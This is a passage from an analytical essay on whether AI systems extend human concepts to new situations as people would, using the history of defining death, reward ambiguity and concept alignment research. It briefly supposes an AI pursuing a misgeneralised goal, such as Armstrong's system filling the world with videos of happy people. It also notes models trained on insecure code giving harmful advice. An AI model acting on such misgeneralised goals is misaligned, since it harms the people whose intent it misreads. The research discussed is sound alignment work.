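So neural networks aren't alone in relying on the wrong cue, and an AI system shouldn't have to meet a standard that no person meets. But a teacher can usually identify a student who has learned only to pass the exam by asking one unexpected question, because the teacher has a good idea of what such students don't know. The scattered failures in *HumanVQA* suggest that people don't yet have a similar understanding of where models fail.

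People also disagree among themselves, which limits how well any model can match them. In *HumanVQA*, participants agreed with each other on 88% of the items that both people and models got right, but only 70% of those that people missed and models got right. Those questions had correct answers, but a borderline case of "dishonest" or "unfair" may not have one, and a majority vote would hide the disagreement. A fairer test would check whether the model is confident where people agree and, where they are divided, is unsure or says that opinions differ.

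### What people expect of a model

People who see a model answer one question form expectations about how it will answer others. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this the human generalization function. They collected 18,972 examples in which a participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate.

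For most pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change how well people expected it to answer the other. Seeing it answer a question about a television comedy, for instance, had no effect on what people expected of its arithmetic. When people did change their minds, they did so in fairly regular ways. A fine-tuned BERT could predict from the text of the two questions whether a person would revise their estimate. Given one pair that changed someone's mind and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the model's answer had been right. People were also more likely to change their beliefs after a wrong answer than after a right one.

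The models often failed to behave as people expected. After Llama-2 70B correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in a football match, people became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical problem, but it got that one wrong. Because of such misplaced confidence, a stronger model can do more harm than a weaker one. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. The second model does at least as well as the first on every question. But a user who sees it do multivariable calculus may trust it with single-variable calculus too, and so get more wrong answers than they would from the first model.

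To test this on real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched each model's performance, with a weight $\alpha$ on the questions the model got wrong. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $b$ is the person's confidence, the score for one question is

$$y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

before the researchers rescale the average to lie between 0 and 1. A user who would rely on the model only when at least 99% confident corresponds to $\alpha = 99$. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score of eight models, at 0.569. At the 99% threshold it had the worst, at 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca 7B had the best, at 0.392.

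The reversal is small. At that threshold almost all the weight falls on the model's wrong answers, so both scores mean that people would have been, on average, a little over 60% confident in wrong answers. The 0.013 gap comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and chance could account for it. The confidence levels are also BERT's predictions of what people would think, not people's own reports. The more solid finding seems to be that people were no better at predicting which questions GPT-4 would get wrong than which ones a far weaker model would.

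These models date from 2023, and people have since had much more practice with AI systems. But models have also become more capable in ways that make it easy to misjudge what they can do. Someone who has watched a model prove a theorem would expect it to be able to count coffee mugs. Kelly and colleagues required, among other things, that failing a question seem absurd given the model's other abilities, and they found enough such questions to make an exam.

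## What the findings imply for human concepts in new situations

People misjudge what a model can do partly because they expect it to generalise as a person would. The experiments and formal results support an argument that it sometimes won't:

1. A finite set of examples of a concept fits several rules, and these rules disagree about some cases outside the set.
2. The examples can't decide between the rules, so the learner's inductive bias does, along with whatever it learned earlier.
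3. The learner's bias may differ from the biases that people share.
4. Some new situations contain cases on which the rules disagree.
5. A learned concept may therefore cover different cases from the human one, even if the two agree on every example and every held-out test.

The first two steps are the most secure. Grue and quus show that rival rules always fit the examples, and held-out tests rule out only the ones that fail on further cases from the same source. So something other than the examples must determine which rule a model learns, and researchers have changed which one it learns by changing only the architecture, the random seed or the earlier training.

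The evidence for the third step is good for image classifiers and small agents, which often followed cues that people would ignore, but mixed for current language models. Language models have learned a great deal from text about how people use words, but in 2025 a commercial model still confirmed or denied the same sum depending on the question's wording.

The fourth step depends on the situation. Moving the coin in CoinRun completely separated the two rules, but many of the new datasets in the accuracy-on-the-line research seem to have left the misleading cues in place.

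The conclusion is therefore well supported as a claim about what can happen, but it doesn't establish how likely that is. If a model learned a rule that differed from the human one in one case in ten thousand, its average accuracy would hardly change, though those few cases might matter more than the rest.

### Three rules for death

The concept of death shows how the steps fit together, but it is only an illustration because the learners were people, not AI systems.

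For most of history, the heart, lungs and brain failed together. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* explains, a severe enough brain injury stopped the breathing and then the heart, while a long failure of the heart and lungs destroyed the brain. Any one of three rules would therefore have fitted nearly every death before 1900: a person is dead when the heart has stopped, when they can't breathe unaided, or when the brain has stopped working. The table applies these rules to one old case and three that later medicine made possible.

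| Patient | Heart rule | Breathing rule | Brain rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of pneumonia in 1890 | dead | dead | dead |
| On a ventilator, with no brain function | alive | dead | dead |
| On a ventilator, conscious but paralysed | alive | dead | alive |
| In heart surgery, with a machine pumping the blood | dead | dead | alive |

Adding "for good" to the heart rule corrects the last row, but the phrase is ambiguous. Some donors give organs after their hearts stop. Surgeons usually wait five minutes to be sure that the heart won't restart by itself, although doctors could sometimes still restart it and have agreed not to. Whether such a heart has stopped for good depends on whether the phrase means "can't restart" or "won't restart". Nobody in 1890 needed to choose between these meanings.

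Ventilators improved in the 1950s, and hospitals began to fill with patients like the one in the second row. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed treating irreversible coma as a criterion for death. According to *Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025), the committee's main reasons were practical. Treatment was expensive and a burden on patients and families. The new criterion also let surgeons take organs that still had blood flow.

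That same year, surgeons in Virginia removed the heart of Bruce Tucker, who had a severe brain injury, without his family's consent. The family sued, and in 1972 the doctors won on the grounds that the state of Tucker's brain meant he was already dead. By then Kansas had passed the first American statute recognising brain death.

Under the Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1981, the model law that most states now use, a person counts as dead if either their circulation and breathing or their whole brain has irreversibly stopped working. Clinton reports that the drafters avoided explaining how the two criteria relate in order to win broad support.

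People still haven't fully settled how to determine death. At least 83 countries have protocols for determining it by a brain criterion, according to *Death pluralism*, but New Jersey lets people opt out of that criterion, and Japan applies it only to those who opt in. Jahi McMath died in 2013 under California law, when doctors applied the brain criterion, but in 2018 under New Jersey law, when they applied the circulatory one. An attempt to revise the American model law began in 2020 and stalled in 2023. *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (Stein, 2026) describes a current dispute over a way of retrieving organs that keeps blood flowing through them. The rule allows doctors to take vital organs only from people who have died.

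### Why more data would not have helped

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses the same example to argue that training data will never be sufficient. According to the paper, every human concept outside mathematics refers to a collection of features that usually occur together. "Model splintering" is its term for what happens when they stop occurring together, and "concept extrapolation" is its term for extending the concept to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. A million more death records from the nineteenth century would not have helped anyone do this, because the features still occurred together then. Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's co-authors, also worked on ACE, the algorithm that proposed two reward functions for CoinRun.

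This history of how death has been defined is simplified. Doctors traditionally checked for breathing and responsiveness as well as a pulse, and American law now recognizes brain death alongside the older criterion. The claim that every concept is a cluster of features with no strict definition is also hard to establish. Some philosophers agree that death is such a cluster, but others think biology supplies a strict definition. The argument still works if the concepts that matter most for an AI system's goals are clusters, as "harm", "consent" and "helpful" probably are.

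In the 2022 AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong imagines an AI system trained on videos, with high rewards for those of happy people and lower rewards for those of sad people. The data fit the goal of making people happy, but they better fit the goal of making videos of happy people, because the rewards depend only on the videos. A powerful system with the second goal might fill the world with such videos.

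Armstrong is fairly optimistic that a system with a good model of the world would at least find the first goal. The existence of real people, who are sometimes happy, explains the videos much better than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter do. He says he believes this strongly but hasn't proved it. Once a system has both candidate goals, people can choose between them, as they did with ACE.

If nobody can choose, Armstrong suggests combining the candidates conservatively, for example by adding their logarithms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has 100 units of resources, that making one person happy costs 10 units, and that a video costs 1. If the system maximises the number of happy people $h$ plus the number of videos $v$, it will make 100 videos and nobody happy. Suppose it instead maximises

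$$\ln h + \ln v \quad \text{subject to} \quad 10h + v = 100$$

It then spends half its resources on each goal, which gives 5 happy people and 50 videos. This happens because, with logarithms, each further video adds less than the one before, while having no happy people would be infinitely bad.

The compromise is wasteful but avoids the disaster. It fails when one candidate assigns positive value to something the other is meant to prevent, such as suffering. Armstrong describes it as a placeholder.

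For death, the nearest equivalent is to count a patient as dead only when the patient meets the criteria of every rule. That avoids treating a living person as dead, but if surgeons had to wait until circulation had irreversibly stopped, many organs would become unusable and some of the patients who needed them would die.

### Concepts and values

A system that misunderstands someone's concepts may also misread what they value. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who prefers a bakery's coffee to a fast-food chain's. She can reach the bakery only through a building that she wrongly believes is locked, so she goes to the chain. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers the chain.

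Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for working out what someone values, represented by a reward function $R$, from their behaviour $b$. The standard version assumes that the person plans with an accurate picture of the situation. Rane and colleagues instead infer the person's own, possibly simplified, picture $m$ at the same time:

$$\Pr(R, m \mid b) \;\propto\; \Pr(b \mid R, m)\,\Pr(R, m)$$

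A combination of values and picture is therefore more probable the better it predicts the behaviour and the more plausible it was to begin with.

The researchers tested this in small mazes with shortcuts that some simulated walkers overlooked. In the hardest scenario, the walker could reach their favourite goal without the shortcuts in only one of three mazes. The standard method confidently inferred the wrong favourite, while the joint method inferred the right one. They also showed the routes to 100 people. In the hardest scenario, 70% identified the favourite correctly, compared with at least 98% in each of the other three.

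The word "prerequisite" in the title is too strong for these results, because the standard method did about as well as the joint one whenever the walkers noticed the shortcuts. Also, someone who overlooks an open door doesn't know a fact, which isn't quite the same as having a different concept. But a family's refusal to let doctors switch off a ventilator can show that the same reasoning applies to concepts.

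Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of families want treatment to continue even for relatives they regard as dead. A family insists on the ventilator 90% of the time if it has this wish or regards the patient as alive, and 5% of the time otherwise. If a family insists, an observer who assumes it accepts brain death as death will conclude that there is a 49% chance it wants treatment for the dead. If the observer allows a 20% chance that the family regards the patient as alive, the figure falls to 18%. The family may share the doctors' goal of caring for the living and disagree only about who is alive.

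In a more general paper, *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that people and AI systems need shared concepts before they can share values. For example, young children think that pouring juice into a taller glass makes more juice, so a child and an adult who both want fair shares may still disagree about what is fair.

The history of the legal definition of death suggests a limit to this argument. Thirty-seven American states adopted the 1981 model law although its supporters disagreed about what death is, and Clinton thinks the law spread partly because it left that question out. People can therefore agree on what to do in particular cases without agreeing on the concept. But such an agreement may not last when a new case arises, as the failed attempt to revise the law shows.

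### Children learn from few examples too

One objection is that children also learn from a finite number of examples, yet two adults who learned the word "dog" from different dogs rarely disagree about whether a new animal is a dog. If examples leave so much open, it is puzzling that people understand each other's words.

Pettit offers an explanation in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*. He imagines creatures like us who can't yet follow rules and asks which ordinary human practices would lead them to do so. Their brains already respond to similar things in similar ways after a few examples, as a pigeon can learn to peck at any triangular door. They also act together. A group hunting a certain kind of animal has to think about the kind itself, and each member has to expect the others to have the same kind in mind.

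Finally, they teach one another, and this changes how they respond to disagreement. When two of them disagree about whether an animal is of the right kind, they assume one of them has made a mistake, perhaps because of a poor view or bad eyesight, and often settle the matter by asking others. Pettit compares them to friends who know a route across a mountain park that none of them could draw. Each friend can usually find the way from one landmark to the next, and the others correct anyone who goes wrong.

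This thought experiment doesn't measure how much each practice contributes, but it suggests why the same examples could narrow down a concept more for a child than for a network. A network lacks the child's body and brain, and in most of the experiments correction ended when training did. Developers do correct chat models through human ratings, but a rating only moves the model towards the approved answer. It doesn't prompt a check on whether the model or the rater misjudged the case.

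Shared biology and mutual correction keep people in agreement on familiar cases and give them a way to argue about unfamiliar ones, but the argument takes time. Doctors, judges and families had both in 1968, and they still disagreed for years about whether some ventilated patients were dead. A widely used AI system could apply its own version of the concept of death millions of times before people finished arguing.

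### Language models have read the arguments

Many of the clearest failures come from classifiers and agents that learned one narrow task. A language model's training text, by contrast, probably includes the Harvard committee's proposal, the court cases and the philosophers' replies, so the model can list the rules for determining death and explain where they differ. This is a strong objection, because the model's version of a concept is less likely to differ from the human one when people have discussed the concept's odd cases at length.

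It has less force for cases that nobody has discussed. Everything written before 1900 would give a model a great deal about death but little to settle whether a warm body with a beating heart and no brain function is a corpse. Today's models would face the same problem with the next technology that separates features we are used to finding together. Franklin and colleagues suggest one such technology, a way to rebuild or heal a destroyed brain. Writers have speculated about that too, but they haven't settled how the word "dead" would apply.

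Human sources may support more than one rule for a concept, even one that people have discussed thoroughly. For brain death, the American model law requires "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain", but the standard examination doesn't test all of those functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several studies in which many patients diagnosed as brain dead still released the hormone vasopressin in a regulated way, which depends on part of the brain. Some doctors reply that this is activity, not a function. An AI model that followed the literal text of the law might count these patients as alive, while one that followed hospital records would count them as dead.

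### Knowing a concept and using it

A model may be able to predict what people would say about a case and still not act accordingly. Suppose a hospital trains a language model to assign nurses to patients, using examples in which every patient with a pulse needed care. The model might explain brain death correctly when asked, but still assign nurses based on whether patients have a pulse, because that was enough in every example.

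Earlier experiments found gaps of this kind. Some models could predict how people would see an optical illusion without judging the picture that way themselves, and models trained on insecure code gave harmful advice while still refusing many harmful requests. Similarly, Rane and colleagues argue that even if research on a network's internal activity shows that it arranges "man", "king", "woman" and "queen" much as people would, this doesn't guarantee that it uses the concepts in a human-like way. They add that training on human ratings shapes a model's behaviour, but that its effect on the model's concepts is unclear.

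Such a model's problem is partly one of motivation rather than concepts, since the model in the hospital needs no further information about death. But training still has to connect the right concept to the model's behaviour, and the examples can fail to determine which concept that is. The same nursing records could fit "alive", "has a pulse" and "would be recorded as alive by the ward".

The remedy depends on whether the model already has the human concept. If it does, designers may be able to name the concept instead of teaching it from scratch, as when researchers told a model which of two numbers to use. Naming won't help a model that lacks the concept. Testing therefore has to cover what the model does as well as what it answers, because the hospital could predict very little about where the nurses will go from a perfect exam result on the definition of death.

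### When people have no settled answer

If people had no settled view of ventilated patients in 1955, an AI system's verdict could not have been wrong, because there was no human verdict to match. The system could still have acted wrongly by treating an open question as closed, for instance by switching off ventilators before anyone had agreed that the patients were dead.

It is also often unclear whether a question is open. In 1981, a presidential commission described the ventilator as masking death. On that view, the brain rule was correct all along and people only discovered how to apply it. Others think that society chose a new boundary for practical reasons. Pettit notes that when a disagreement lasts, people may conclude that the concept is undefined for such cases, or each side may go on believing that the other is mistaken.

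A clearer example of an open case is a living person whom doctors freeze in the hope of reviving them later. DeGrazia (2021), in *Notes to The Definition of Death*, writes that someone in this state "seems neither alive nor dead". If an AI system confidently classified the person as either alive or dead, its answer would go beyond what human usage supports.

### What "as humans would" could mean

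To judge whether a system applies a concept to new situations as humans would, someone has to decide which human judgments to use as the standard. At least three standards are possible, and a system could meet one while failing another.

| Standard | The system fails if it | No clear answer when |
|---|---|---|
| Present verdicts | departs from what people would say now | people are divided or have never considered the case |
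| Verdicts after reflection | departs from what people would say once they knew the facts and had heard the arguments | reflection leads them to different answers |
| Verdicts of an authorised body | breaks the rule that the body has made | the body hasn't ruled, or two bodies disagree |

People's present verdicts are the easiest standard to measure, and most of the comparisons between models and people in the previous section used them. But a system that matches those verdicts also copies people's present mistakes. Armstrong's example is the path from the statement that "all men are created equal" to votes for women. A system built in 1776 to match the views of the time would have applied "equal" much more narrowly than most people now think right. It would have met the standard of present verdicts but failed the standard of reflection.

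Pettit's account also allows a whole generation to be wrong about a colour. On this account, a thing is red if it is disposed to look red to competent observers in ideal conditions, with nothing hindering their judgement. This works well for colours because people largely agree about what counts as a hindrance, such as poor light or colour blindness, but there is no agreement about whose judgements about death are unhindered.

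People may not reach the same conclusions through reflection, either. Many philosophers and bioethicists think that a person dies when they permanently lose the capacity for consciousness, even if they can still breathe unaided. No country has adopted this view in law, so a system that followed it would count some patients as dead who are legally alive everywhere. Armstrong doubts that human values have a "true essence" for reflection to discover, and adds that judging whether an extension is good already draws on our values. If so, developers who choose a procedure for reflection partly choose its results.

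An authorised body, such as a legislature or a medical college, can set a definite rule that engineers can test against. But its reasons may have little to do with the concept, like the Harvard committee's concern about costs, and the rule may apply only within its jurisdiction. By this standard, a system that counted McMath as dead in 2014 would have been right in California and wrong in New Jersey.

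Henry Beecher, who chaired the Harvard committee, opposed writing a definition of death into law because medicine was changing quickly and the definition might soon be out of date. The drafter of the Kansas law wanted a legal definition anyway, to protect doctors from lawsuits. Developers who write definitions into an AI system face a similar choice between giving people a rule they can rely on now and staying free to change it later.

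For most uses, authorised rules seem the best standard where they exist, and current judgments where people largely agree. The judgments people would reach on reflection are more useful as a reason to keep both standards open to revision than as a training target, because nobody can yet check whether a system has matched them.

### Asking people

When the rules disagree and no standard settles which is right, a system could stop and ask a person. This leaves the decision with people, so the system doesn't need to have extended the concept correctly. But the system, or someone watching it, has to recognise that the case is unusual.

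A system that had learned the heart rule would treat a patient on a ventilator as a clear case, because the patient has a steady pulse. Designers can make a system compare several candidate rules and ask for guidance when they disagree, but this works only if the right rules are among the candidates. Training several copies of the system and checking for disagreement doesn't solve the problem either, because all the copies may have learned the same shortcut.

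A system that asked about everything new would ask far too many questions. In his interview with Armstrong, Daniel Filan points out that the record of all Bitcoin transactions grows to a new length almost every day, so in one sense every day is unlike all the training data. Armstrong agrees that concepts are splintering constantly in this sense. People ignore nearly all such changes because they judge them irrelevant. A system would have to make the same judgement, and "relevant" is itself a human concept that the system may have learned imperfectly.

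Even a good detector would raise many false alarms. As an invented example, suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day, 10 of which people need to settle, and the detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the others. People would receive about 509 questions a day, and only 9 would matter. Reviewers might soon start approving everything without much thought.

It may be easier to base the decision to ask on what the system is about to do. If a person had to approve any step that can't be undone, such as switching off a ventilator, then a person would decide the case of the patient in the second row of the table, even if nobody had realised that the concept of death was in question. This rule would still miss harm that builds up through small, reversible decisions, such as checking a little less often on patients the system classifies as dead.
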